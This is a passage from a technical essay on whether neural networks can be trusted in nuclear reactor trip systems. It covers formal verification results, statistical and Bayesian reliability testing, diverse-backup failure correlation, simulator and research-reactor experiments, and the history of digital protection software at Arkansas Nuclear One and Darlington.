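| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Steering an aircraft along a taxiway | 4 | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| Generating a road image and judging distance in it | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | 21 of 21 |
| Setting the output of power stations on a grid | 22 to 402 | 4,000 to 680,000 | 63 of 69 |
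| Classifying small photographs | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| Classifying small photographs with a vision transformer | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |

The collision-avoidance networks are the most similar to the boiling-margin network, since they have 300 units and take a few physical quantities as inputs. The winner and two other tools settled all 186 cases within the limit of about two minutes per case, proving 139 properties and refuting 47. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days and some never finished.

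The number of inputs seems to matter more than the size of the network. The winner settled every case for the image generator, which has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. It settled fewer than two-thirds of the cases for the vision transformers, which are about a thousand times smaller than the largest generator but have 3,072 inputs. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both photograph tasks, had removed the easiest cases from them, and the generator cases allowed each input to vary only within a small range.

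Another disadvantage of image recognition is that nobody can write down, as a set of inequalities, which pixel values make up a picture of a pedestrian. Researchers therefore verify only that the network's answer stays the same when every pixel of one photograph becomes slightly brighter or darker. When a network has only a few physical inputs, an engineer can state upper and lower limits for each that cover the whole operating range. One set of 2025 cases required proofs over the entire range of states of simple control systems with two to six variables, and the winner settled all twelve.

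*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest round, which had 3,618 cases. α,β-CROWN won again. A team at Stony Brook University used the AI coding tool Claude Code to write the second-placed verifier in two months. The competition also adopted a new format in which a property can refer to the same network more than once, so an engineer can state that an output must always rise when a given input rises. The organisers included 50 such cases for the collision-avoidance networks.

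Such a property would help a protection engineer, because a subchannel code is far too complicated to write into the verifier as a condition. Suppose the code's ratio and the network's both rise steadily with flow. The code gives 1.280 at 90 per cent flow, and the network gives 1.285 at 91 per cent. Then at every flow in between, the code's ratio is at least 1.280 and the network's is at most 1.285, so the network cannot exceed the code by more than 0.005. The engineer has to run the code at points close enough together that the ratio barely changes between them. That is feasible with four inputs but not with ten, where engineers would have to settle for broader properties that need fewer runs.

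*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* concludes that all existing verifiers can handle only relatively small networks. It also describes a way to use an incomplete proof, in which engineers certify the network over most of the input region and switch on a runtime safeguard only in the part that the verifier could not settle. In the reactor, the channel could use the network wherever the proof holds and a conventional trip at 1.35 everywhere else. The switch would depend only on the measured inputs, so it would raise no false alarms in the certified part.

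### Gaps between the proof and the plant

A proof is valid only for the input region and property it covers. If the region stops at 60 per cent flow, the network may return anything at 59 per cent, so the channel needs a range check that trips the reactor when inputs fall outside the proved region. A proof that the ratio stays below 1.30 also does not show that the computer delivers the ratio in time.

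Choosing the input region is a safety decision. A verifier may find a counterexample that combines full power, half flow and almost no rise in coolant temperature. If engineers exclude this combination as physically impossible, the proof might succeed. But a shared calibration error in the flow transmitters could still produce those readings, and the proof would not cover them. Engineers would have to keep those inputs in the region or add a physics check that rejects them.

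When a network moves equipment, its effect on the plant matters as well as its output. Sasaki et al. (2026), who report on a companion competition for control systems, distinguish properties of a network alone from properties of the system it controls. For example, a proof that the spray-valve network never commands more than half opening does not show that coolant pressure stays above 130 bar. Showing that requires a model of how the pressure responds, and the result is only as reliable as that model.

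The network in the proof also differs slightly from the one in the computer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that current verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas the installed computer rounds its calculations. They suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error, as a possible remedy. This difference caused trouble in the 2025 competition, where some counterexamples violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another, so the organisers tightened the rules for 2026. An engineer could allow for small rounding errors by proving a stricter limit, such as 1.299 instead of 1.300.

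Finally, verifiers are programs and have faults too. The α,β-CROWN team supplied the 2025 competition with 50 false properties, some with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Its own verifier found counterexamples to all 50, though the team knew how it had built the cases. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 of them as true, and another tool, CORA, reported 18 as true. The longer-term remedy Kaulen and colleagues name is to require each verifier to output its proof so that a separate program can check it. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier, and a safety case would only need to rely on the checker.

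Despite these weaknesses, proof is still more reliable than sampling. One competitor, SobolBox, samples inputs and then looks for counterexamples near the most extreme outputs. In a task with 30 inputs, it reported that 795 of 1,080 properties were true. The winning verifier proved 433 and found counterexamples to the other 647, so SobolBox missed a counterexample in at least 362 cases.

Some of this work in nuclear research concerns fusion. *Evaluation and Verification of Physics-Informed Neural Models of the Grad-Shafranov Equation* (2025) applies a verifier called Marabou to networks that calculate how magnetic fields hold the plasma in a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. Like the margin estimator, these networks are meant to replace a slow physical calculation with a faster one.

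### Counting failure-free demands

Statistical testing does not have to find every failing input. It puts a limit on how often the network fails. Suppose the network's true pfd is p, and testers present it with n simulated demands, each chosen independently. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want n to be large enough that a network this unreliable would pass only one time in twenty:

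(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a pfd of 0.001, this is −2.9957 ÷ −0.0010005, which rounds up to 2,995 demands. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the testers need roughly 3 ÷ p demands.

| Pfd to support | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
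| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

The 95 per cent confidence figure means that a network with a pfd of 0.001 or worse would fail at least once in 19 out of 20 such test series. It is not the probability that the pfd is below 0.001. If the network fails once, the testers need about 4,700 demands in total to support the same claim.

A single plant would take far too long to accumulate 3,000 real demands, so testers have to simulate them. If each simulation takes a minute, one computer can complete 30,000 in three weeks. Computing time is therefore a small obstacle, and it is harder to justify the assumptions behind the formula.

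The first assumption is that each kind of accident makes up the same share of simulated demands as of real ones. Suppose one real demand in 100 is a pump failure with an unusual distribution of power, and the network fails on half of these and on nothing else. Its probability of failure on demand is 0.005. If the test generator never produces that combination, the network will pass every test, however many are run. Testers can include more of the rare accidents and correct for this afterwards, but only if they know how rare each kind is.

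The demands must also be independent. A simulated accident that lasts 30 seconds, sampled ten times a second, gives 300 sets of measurements but only one demand. Ten such accidents give 3,000 sets of measurements, and a tester who counted them as 3,000 demands would claim a pfd of 0.001 when the evidence supports only about 0.26.

Statistical testing depends on judging each result correctly. If the check misses half of the failures, a run of 2,995 demands with no recorded failures supports a pfd of only 0.002. The boiling-margin network would probably be checked against the subchannel code that supplied its training data. Where that code is wrong, the network will probably make the same error, and the test will record a success.

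The last assumption is that the network stays the same. After any retraining, the count of test demands restarts at zero. Each version also needs new demands because, as Adelard warns, repeated rounds of testing and retraining can fit the network to the test cases. The testers also need to know how many versions there were. If developers train 20 networks, each with a pfd of 0.001, the chance that at least one passes its own series of 2,995 demands is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Presenting only the successful network would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

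### Why the probabilities do not multiply

A designer who adds a diverse backup may hope to test the two channels separately and multiply their probabilities of failure on demand (pfds). Multiplying is valid only if a demand that is hard for one channel is no harder than usual for the other. If the same 1 per cent of demands are hard for both, for example, the product will underestimate the probability that both channels fail.

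| | Hard demands (1%) | Easy demands (99%) | Average pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network fails | 50% | 0.5% | 0.00995 |
| Backup fails | 1% | 0.001% | 0.00011 |
| Both fail | 0.5% | 0.000005% | 0.00005 |

Multiplying the two averages gives about 0.0000011, or one missed trip in 900,000 demands. The true figure is about 0.00005, or one in 20,000, about 46 times worse. Almost all the joint failures come from the hard demands, where the network fails half the time and the backup is a thousand times less reliable than usual. Even this calculation assumes that the two channels fail independently within each group.

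Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published the general model in 1985. They considered programs that separate teams write to the same specification, and gave each demand x a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. For two programs developed independently,

joint pfd = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if all demands are equally difficult. Otherwise, two independently written programs fail together more often than the product of their failure rates. Two separately trained networks with the failure rates in the table fail together on 1 demand in 400, while the product of their rates is 1 in 10,000.

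Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to channels that developers build by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

joint pfd = average of θ₁ × average of θ₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance measures how far the same demands are difficult for both channels. In the example it accounts for 98 per cent of the joint pfd. It can also be negative. Suppose the backup has almost the same average pfd as before, but fails on only 0.001 per cent of the demands that are hard for the network and on 0.011 per cent of the others. The two channels then fail together about half as often as we would expect from multiplying their average pfds. A designer should therefore look for a backup that is reliable on the demands that are hard for the network, even if another backup has a slightly better average pfd.

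Testers can avoid estimating the covariance by testing both channels on the same demands. To support a joint pfd of 0.00005, they need about 60,000 demands on which at least one channel trips. They can also test the network only on demands that the backup misses. To show that the network catches nine in ten of these, the formula requires 29 successes in a row. But if the backup misses one demand in 1,000, testers have to simulate about 29,000 demands to find 29 that it misses. These 29 must be a random sample of the backup's real failures, so testers cannot simply invent difficult accidents.

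### Adding prior confidence

The formula for failure-free demands ignores what assessors usually know about a network before testing it. They may have inspected the training data, or a verifier may have proved some useful properties. Bayesian inference combines this prior confidence with the test results, but an assessor normally has to state a complete probability distribution for the pfd, and an optimistic choice can produce an optimistic result.

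Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only a few beliefs, such as 50 per cent confidence that the pfd is no higher than 0.0001. The method then considers every distribution that agrees with those beliefs and uses the one that gives the worst result. Suppose the assessor wants to claim a pfd of at most 0.001. In the worst case, the favourable half of the belief sits exactly at 0.0001 and the other half just above 0.001. If c is the prior confidence, then after n failure-free demands,

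confidence in the claim = c × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ [c × 0.9999ⁿ + (1 − c) × 0.999ⁿ]

| Prior confidence that the pfd is at most 0.0001 | Confidence in 0.001 after 3,000 failure-free demands | Failure-free demands needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | about 5,700 |
| 50% | 94% | about 3,300 |
| 90% | 99% | about 800 |

Prior confidence has a large effect, and a neural network will probably start near the top of the table. Assessors trust conventional software partly because its developers followed methods that prevent faults and remove them at each stage. Adelard says these methods help less with a network, because nobody can trace the design intent into the weights. Assessors also sometimes allow for the possibility that a conventional program is perfect, with a pfd of exactly zero. According to Bensalem and colleagues, perfection seems unlikely for machine learning models in any real application,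 because their failures are so easy to find. A small network with a property proved over its whole input region might be an exception, though it would be perfect only with respect to that property.

The conservative method can also drop the assumption of independent tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives limits on the probability of failure on demand that allow for dependence, and warns that in the worst case even a very slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, applied such methods to nuclear plant safety and self-driving cars. They found that unless an assessor has a certain level of confidence before testing begins, good results eventually lower the assessor's confidence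 that the system is reliable enough.

Passing more tests can make an assessor less confident in a system, as a simplified example shows. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the network has a pfd of 0.0001 and that the tests are independent. The assessor sees a 10 per cent chance that the pfd is instead 0.01 and the tests are all near-copies of one another, so that the network passes all of them or none. The chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure is only 5 per cent in the first case but 99 per cent in the second. A long run without failures is therefore stronger evidence of a bad test generator than of a good network, and the assessor's confidence in the good network falls from 90 to 87 per cent after 3,000 successes and to 31 per cent after 30,000. Salako and Zhao also found situations in which a few failures would leave the assessor more confident than none, although in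 general each failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst-case probability that a program will operate without failure. That probability may be more useful to a plant owner than a probability of failure on demand (pfd). For example, a protection function with a pfd of 0.001 that faces 50 demands in the life of a plant has a 95 per cent chance of meeting them all.

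### The dispute over putting a number on a network

The Canadian, British and American regulators wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. Adelard concluded in 2026 that an AI component cannot at present achieve the same reliability as conventional software, whether measured per demand or per year. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from aviation, rail and car companies, lists probabilistic assessment first among seven main challenges. Bensalem and colleagues, however, treat the probability of failure on demand (pfd) as the total probability of the inputs on which the network is wrong, and propose to estimate it statistically with a guarantee on the estimate.

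The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of AI in mind. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC argue that testing alone cannot give significant assurance, because the number of internal states multiplies as a system becomes more complex. They also note that many AI systems change in service, which can make earlier results obsolete. Neither point applies to a fixed network that calculates a ratio from the current measurements, since it has no memory and never changes. Adelard makes an exception for "the simplest applications", which may include a network with four numerical inputs and a conventional calculation to compare it with.

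The two sides also want tests to show different things. Adelard's point about failures between tested inputs is a strong objection to the claim that a network has no dangerous inputs. It is a weaker objection to the claim that such inputs account for fewer than one demand in 1,000, because testing that claim requires only a random sample of demands, not extrapolation between tested points. Adelard itself recommends treating a network's failures as if they were random, and statistical testing makes the same assumption.

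The statistical side makes strong assumptions of its own. The definition that Bensalem and colleagues use requires a correct answer for every input and a known probability for each input. Even so, they consider ultra-high reliability unlikely for machine learning models. They disagree with the regulators about whether anyone can estimate the reliability of these models, but largely agree with Adelard that it will be lower than that of the best conventional software.

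The regulators' doubt seems most justified when it comes to the probabilities of the inputs. Let u be the share of real demands that are unlike anything the simulator produces. If simulated tests support a pfd of 0.0001, and the network might fail on every unfamiliar demand, then

worst-case real pfd = 0.0001 × (1 − u) + u

If u is 0.01, the real pfd could be as high as 0.0101, about a hundred times the tested figure. More simulated tests would not reduce u. Engineers would need about 3,000 real demands, all of kinds that the simulator covers, to show by counting that u is below 0.001, and about 300 to show that it is below 0.01. A large fleet of similar reactors may have recorded that many trips, but very few would have been serious accidents.

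Engineers know what a conventional trip will do even in an accident that nobody has simulated. If the pressure reaches the set point, the comparator trips, whatever caused the rise. A proof can give a small network some of this predictability. In an unforeseen accident, the network still receives readings of power, pressure, temperature and flow. If those readings lie in the proved region, the network's ratio stays close to the subchannel code's ratio, and engineers no longer have to assume in the worst case that the network fails. The code or the transmitters could still be wrong in that accident, but a conventional calculation of the margin carries the same risk.

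## Experiments on simulators and research reactors

Most of what researchers know about neural networks in reactors comes from connecting them to simulators and, in a few cases, to small research reactors. In an early study, Marseguerra, Ricotti and Zio (1996) trained two networks to follow the pressure in a healthy pressuriser, the vessel that controls coolant pressure in a pressurised water reactor. Any gap between the networks' predictions and the plant's signals would reveal a fault. Many later detectors work on the same principle. The experiments closest to a safety function also test the network with faulty sensors or on accidents outside its training data, or add a component that can overrule it.

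### Inferring the temperature inside the fuel

The Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC) includes a network much like the boiling-margin network. A team led from North Carolina State University designed NAMAC to advise reactor operators and tested it on a simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho that shut down in 1994. Two pumps drive sodium through the reactor's core. If one slows down, the fuel heats up, most of all at its centre. The team assumed that no sensor could measure the temperature there, so the network infers it from three sodium temperatures, two below the core and one above it.

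Other parts of NAMAC list possible speeds for the healthy pump, predict the fuel temperature each would produce, and recommend the best speed. A discrepancy checker then compares the plant's response with the prediction and calls for a trip if they differ too much.

In *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, Lin, Athe and colleagues (2020) trained the first version of NAMAC on 1,024 simulated accidents. In all of them the first pump lost half its speed over 50 seconds, and only the second pump's response varied. In the demonstration, NAMAC received ten seconds of readings after the fault began and recommended running the second pump at 150 per cent of normal speed. Without action, the fuel would have reached 698.8 °C, above the limit of 685 °C. With the recommended action it peaked at 655.5 °C, fairly close to NAMAC's prediction of 664.1 °C.

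Three ordinary temperature readings can therefore provide enough information to manage this accident, but a trip would need more accuracy than the team required. The inferred temperature was wrong by up to 13 °C, and the team accepted average errors of up to 30 °C. Without corrective action, the accident exceeded the limit by less than 14 °C. In a trip channel, a network that read 25 °C low throughout would have met the team's criterion, but its peak reading would have been 674 °C, below the limit, and it would not have tripped the reactor.

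The demonstration did not test speed either. The simulation program, GOTHIC, stood still while NAMAC worked out its recommendation.

Lin and colleagues also simulated the loss of one temperature sensor, replacing its reading with the average of the valid readings. When the sensor in one of the lower positions failed, the inferred fuel temperature began to fluctuate drastically ten seconds later. For the other two sensors, the delay was about twenty seconds. A safety system that replaces a lost signal with a plausible average does not use the loss to trip the reactor, and the network's output may look normal for some time.

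The team then made the pump slow down faster than in any training case, and NAMAC predicted that a significant share of unsafe outcomes would be safe. Lin and colleagues write that the discrepancy checker would detect such cases and recommend a trip, but they left it out of this test.

### Unfamiliar accidents and noisy sensors

A year later, *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2021) compared the original kind of network, which treats each moment separately, with a recurrent network, which also carries information forward from earlier moments. Both were trained on accidents with a 50 per cent pump fault. The table gives the mean squared error of the inferred temperature.

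| Test | Original type | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% pump fault, as in training | 2.62 | 1.94 |
| 25% pump fault | 18.96 | 4.93 |
| 75% pump fault | 23.33 | 1.41 |
| Training accidents with 0.1% noise on the sodium temperature above the core | 3.10 | 192.76 |

The recurrent network coped much better with unfamiliar faults. But noise of about 0.4 °C on a single input, the temperature above the core, raised its squared error a hundredfold, and so its typical error about tenfold. Lin and colleagues explain that a recurrent network responds strongly to how fast a reading changes, and noise makes a steady temperature appear to jump. The original type tolerated this noise but did worse than the recurrent network when the noise affected either of the other two inputs. The recurrent network would therefore have seemed more robust if the team had tested only unfamiliar faults, and less robust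 if they had tested only noise above the core.

A network's performance depends heavily on its inputs. In *Development of the Machine Learning-based Safety Significant Factor Inference Model* (2020), Lee trained a recurrent network for the same project. Its estimates stayed within 1 per cent of the true fuel temperature despite 5 per cent noise, and its most useful input was the flow through the failing pump. The network also handled pump conditions up to 20 per cent outside the training range, but performed poorly beyond that.

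Tuning can make the problem worse by improving a network's accuracy on familiar accidents at the expense of unfamiliar ones. Lin and colleagues had a search program try 100 combinations of settings for the network that predicts future temperatures, and compared the combination it selected with settings they had picked themselves after varying one at a time. On accidents from the database that supplied the training data, the program's settings gave an average error of 1.18 °C, against 1.70 °C for the hand-picked settings. On two databases with a different mix of accidents, the program's settings did worse, with average errors of 6.95 °C against 4.43 °C and 3.08 °C against 2.62 °C.

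A recurrent network's memory also complicates the safety argument. The prediction network's mean squared error was 2,219 with no earlier readings and 9.9 with five seconds of them. If the computer restarted during an accident, its channel would therefore need to stay tripped until the network had enough readings. Testers would also have to check sequences of measurements, since the same current readings can produce different outputs depending on the earlier ones.

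### The discrepancy checker

Lin and colleagues tested the second version of NAMAC on 46 pump failures of different sizes and speeds. On average, its predictions of power and fuel temperature met the accuracy requirement in 96 per cent of cases. This average obscures the severe cases, where errors were largest: when the pump lost all its driving torque, and when the torque fell by more than 5 per cent per second.

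The checker calls for a trip when the predicted and observed values of either quantity differ, on average, by more than 10 per cent of the normal value. Three of the 46 cases exceeded this limit, all with a complete and very rapid loss of torque. Encouragingly, the checker would have reacted to the most severe accidents. But the results do not include the fuel temperature after such a trip, which would show whether the trip came in time.

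There are two reasons to doubt that it would. In the demonstration, the fault began at 10 seconds and the checker made its comparisons at 100 and 200 seconds, so the first check came 90 seconds after the fault. That would have been too late in the untreated accident of the 2020 study, where the fuel reached 698.8 °C only 53.5 seconds after the fault began. The checker's limit of 10 per cent of the normal fuel temperature is also loose, because it allows a difference of about 61 °C when the safety limit is only 79 °C above normal. Lin and colleagues chose 10 per cent only for demonstration, and a real design could use a tighter limit and check continuously.

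A more basic weakness is that the checker has no measured fuel temperature to compare with the prediction, so it uses the diagnosis network's estimate. If that estimate is too low, the checker compares two wrong numbers and may find that they agree. The checker also uses a power reading from a sensor, but power may change little while the fuel overheats.

*Using Generative AI to Implement the Discrepancy Checker* explores using a generative transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to alert operators to situations outside NAMAC's scope. Such a checker might recognise more kinds of trouble than a 10 per cent limit does, but it would have the usual weakness of a trained monitor.

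### Finding faulty sensors in a pressurised water reactor model

In *Fault Detection and Isolation of a Pressurized Water Reactor*, Naimi, Deng and colleagues (2022) applied the 1996 principle to a simplified model of such a reactor running at 80 to 100 per cent of full power. Two small networks, with five and six hidden units, learned how power and coolant temperature normally respond to the power operators demand. The system raised an alarm when a measurement differed from the network's prediction by more than a threshold.

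The team injected constant and drifting errors into the power and temperature sensors, and offset or saturation faults into the control rod system. A monitor that checks only the power sensor could easily miss a fault in it. If the sensor starts to read 2 per cent low, the automatic controller withdraws the rods until the reading matches the demand again. The power display then looks normal, but the reactor is running about 2 per cent above the displayed power, and the extra heat raises the coolant temperature. In the simulations, a constant error in the power sensor was more obvious in the temperature than in the power.

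A second program then identified the fault. Naimi and colleagues ran 100 simulations of each of eight fault cases, two of which involved simultaneous faults. A neural network identified the fault correctly in 57.5 per cent of the test samples. A much simpler method, which finds the most similar recorded examples and takes a vote among them, was correct in 85.3 per cent. The network could barely distinguish some faults. It identified one of them correctly 44.9 per cent of the time and mistook it for another 42.6 per cent of the time.

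These figures measure how often the program named the right fault, not how often it detected one. All eight categories were faults, so the program never had to decide whether the plant was healthy, and a misnamed fault still counts as detected. Maintenance staff would need the right name to know which component to repair, but for a trip, detection matters more than the name, and the study does not report how often the alarm threshold missed a fault or raised a false alarm.

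Results like these also depend on how researchers separate training data from test data. In *Artificial neural network for predicting nuclear power plant dynamic behaviors*, El-Sefy, Yosri and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict fuel temperature and steam pressure from 32 simulated disturbances. They took eleven versions of each disturbance and recorded both outputs every second for 80 seconds, which gave 57,024 samples. They then randomly assigned 70 per cent of the samples to training, 15 per cent to validation and 15 per cent to testing.

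Under this scheme, a test sample from second 41 of a simulation usually has a neighbour from second 40 or 42 of the same simulation in the training set. A good score therefore mainly shows that the network can fill a gap of a second or two. El-Sefy and colleagues also tested their network successfully on new disturbances, which is better evidence, though these were also simulated.

### A safety filter with an inaccurate model

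A safety filter can correct a learned controller's dangerous commands before they reach the plant. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) describes such a filter for a simulated reactor cooled by molten salt. A controller trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) proposes how the plant should follow changes in power demand. The filter, called a reference governor, predicts how each proposal would affect the plant and adjusts the proposal only if it would break one of three fixed limits.

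The governor makes its predictions with a surrogate, a fast approximation of a detailed reactor simulation. In one test, the surrogate slightly underestimated how much the temperature would respond while the power was changing. The governor therefore approved a command that, in the detailed simulation, broke the limit it was supposed to enforce. The governor's logic had worked correctly, and the violation came from the error in the surrogate's prediction.

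A reference governor can be less cautious than the Simplex rule for the spray valve, which assumed the worst possible command, but its guarantee depends on how accurately it predicts the effect of the actual command. Designers can add a margin for prediction error. If the surrogate never underestimates the temperature by more than 5 °C, a governor that enforces a limit of 695 °C will keep the plant below 700 °C. The 5 °C bound must hold in all conditions, including rapid power changes.

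Researchers may soon compare such controllers on real equipment. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) describes a platform at Purdue University that supports conventional, learned and predictive control of a research reactor. The predictive controller computes its commands within limits on power, how fast power may change, and how strongly the commands may speed up the chain reaction.

### Measurements from real reactors

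Real measurements are messier than simulated ones. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis, 2025) lists noise, outliers and missing values as typical problems, and adds that operators may handle the same situation differently. It uses data from PUR-1, which has fully digital instrumentation and records more than 2,000 quantities.

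Their monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs and then tries to reconstruct them. The team trained it on normal data, so it needs no examples of faults, and it should reconstruct abnormal readings poorly. A large error in one sensor can spoil the reconstruction of the others, which makes it hard to tell which sensor is at fault, so the team added weights that highlight particular sensors and moments. When applied to four radiation detectors, the monitor identified which ones were faulty and for how long, including when faults overlapped.

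Vasili and colleagues warn that the reconstruction error from a real fault may be no larger than the normal variation. The boiling-margin monitor had the same overlap. Missed faults are also hard to count in real data. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* (2026) describes a search for unusual patterns in measurements from SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor. When nobody has labelled the faults in the records, researchers can count a monitor's alarms but not the faults it missed, unless they insert some faults themselves.

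In *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization*, Dahm, Vasili and colleagues (2025) did insert faults, in a situation much closer to protection. PUR-1 has a de-energise-to-trip button that drops the control rods fully in less than a second. They simulated cases in which the button had no effect because of a malfunction or a cyberattack. In some cases they also falsified up to three of the signals sent to a remote monitoring station, or flooded its network with traffic. A monitor had to detect from the remaining data that something was wrong and determine whether an attack was the cause.

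The team compared several learning methods and preferred a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees and is not a neural network. It achieved an F1 score of 100 per cent on most tests, meaning that it raised no false alarms and missed no abnormal cases in those tests. Dahm and colleagues still saw a need to distinguish complex events better.

A perfect score on a live reactor is impressive, but it comes from a small number of independent events. The team collected over 13.8 million data points, all from normal operation and eight kinds of simulated event at one reactor. The experiment also assumed that an attacker could not reach the sensors themselves or the monitor. The monitor ran outside the control network and only received data, so it could not trip the reactor or prevent a trip. That made the experiment safe to run, but it did not test what would happen if the plant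 acted on the monitor's output.

### The distance between the experiments and a power plant

A research reactor can show how a network performs with real sensors, noise and delays, but it cannot produce most of the accidents that matter in a power plant. According to *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025), the research reactor PUR-1 is licensed to produce 10 kilowatts of heat. A large pressurised water reactor produces about 300,000 times more. PUR-1's power is too low for any experiment to bring its fuel close to a boiling crisis.

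Simulators can produce such accidents, but only in simplified form. Lin and colleagues used GOTHIC both to train NAMAC and to stand in for the plant, so that they could separate the networks' errors from the simulator's. This is sensible when developing a network, but this kind of test cannot detect a mistake in GOTHIC itself, for example in how it models reverse flow through a stopped pump.

Researchers can narrow the gap between simulator and plant without endangering a reactor. They can train a network on one simulation program and test it on another written by a different team, although both programs may be based on the same measurements. They can also use records of real tests, such as the loss-of-flow tests at Experimental Breeder Reactor II, which specialists have already compared with GOTHIC simulations. Feeding the recorded sodium temperatures to NAMAC's network would show whether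 it responds sensibly to real readings, even if nobody measured the fuel temperature it is meant to infer.

None of these experiments tests a complete fail-safe arrangement, in which a monitor detects a network's error and a fallback keeps the plant within its limits. For the boiling-margin network, such a test could start with an accident in a simulator that played no part in training. The testers would feed the resulting measurements to four real channels, make all the flow readings 5 per cent too high, and let the networks, monitors and relays run at their actual speed. They would then record the lowest true boiling ratio before the rods took effect. The result would not depend on average accuracy, so an arrangement with a mediocre network could pass if its monitor and fallback acted in time. A single false reading that caused errors in both the network and its monitor could make the arrangement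 fail, even if the network were excellent.

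## Operating experience with digital protection and with AI in plants

Public sources describe no power reactor that uses a neural network to determine when to trip, so there is no service record to examine. The nearest precedent is ordinary software, which entered protection systems in the late 1970s. It posed a problem for regulators because nobody could be sure of finding all its faults, and every copy would contain the same ones. Plants in the United States, Canada and Britain dealt with this in different ways.

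### Core protection calculators at Arkansas Nuclear One

Combustion Engineering's core protection calculators estimate the margin to departure from nucleate boiling, the same quantity the boiling-margin network estimates, and the highest local heat output in the core. They calculate both from power, flow, temperature, pressure and control rod position, and trip the reactor if either reaches its limit. NRC's *Digital Computer Protection System* identifies Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 2 as the first application of digital computers to such trips. *Report on Arkansas Nuclear One, Unit 2 Nuclear Power Plant* (1978), a letter from NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, describes four redundant computers that read the plant's sensors and receive rod positions from two other computers.

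The NRC's review criteria had been written for analogue circuits and did not suit a computer. The owner developed extensive tests for the hardware and software. NRC staff found the system acceptable subject to several issues that seemed to have solutions, six of which were still open at the time of the letter. The letter gives no failure probability. The committee concluded that there was "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk, provided the owner and the staff dealt with the outstanding items.

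One dispute concerned the cables that carried data from the calculators to the plant's main computer. NRC staff wanted the owner to disconnect them after each startup. William Kerr, a member of the committee, found the staff's arguments unconvincing and thought the extra information could make the protection more reliable. The developers of a neural network would want the same kind of connection, because they need records of the network's inputs to detect drift. A link that can only send data outward would address much of the concern about interference.

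Experience at the plant soon led the owner to change the software. Lipinski (1981), in *Review of Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 2 Experience with Core Protection Calculators*, pointed out that some of the changes were not in the safe direction. One made the program reject a spurious open-wire signal from the rod position circuit. In a de-energise-to-trip system, a broken wire should be treated as a reason to trip, but software that rejects false open-wire signals might also reject a real one.

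The other change shortened a time constant in a calculation that compensates for delays, because the measured signal was noisy. Suppose such a calculation adds to each reading its rate of change multiplied by two seconds. If the margin is falling steadily, the channel trips two seconds before the uncorrected reading would reach the set point. Halving the multiplier halves the effect of the noise but delays the trip by a second.

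Lipinski, an engineer at Argonne National Laboratory, wanted to know which changes an owner could make without NRC review. When an owner changes a particular input or constant, a reviewer can at least see the change and work out its direction. If the owner retrained a neural network to tolerate noise, the reviewer would have no such constant to inspect.

In August 1982 Combustion Engineering reported a discrepancy in the calculators' software. It concerned certain plants of the company's design, including the Arkansas unit (NRC, 1983). Copying software from plant to plant can put the same fault in a whole fleet as easily as in the four channels of one plant.

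A hardware failure in the calculators at Palo Verde Unit 2 in Arizona in 2005 could have affected several redundant channels, according to NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*. Nuclear Engineering International cites the owner's October 2005 report of a shutdown that the plant's technical specifications required because the calculators were inoperable.

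### Darlington's shutdown software

Each of the four reactors at Ontario's Darlington station has two shutdown systems. One drops rods into the core and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. Kelly explains in *Parnas Tables* that the trip logic was, for the first time, entirely in software, with 7,000 lines of Fortran and 13,000 of Pascal. Different teams designed the two systems for different computers. But the three channels within each system ran identical trip computers, so a software fault could disable all three.

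In 1987 the Atomic Energy Control Board, then Canada's nuclear regulator, doubted that the station's software and its documentation were adequate, although the station's owner, Ontario Hydro, had already built and tested the software. The regulator turned to the computer scientist David Parnas, who proposed a check that did not depend on choosing the right tests. Engineers would write the required behaviour as mathematical tables, others would derive tables of the program's actual behaviour from the code, and inspectors would compare the two.

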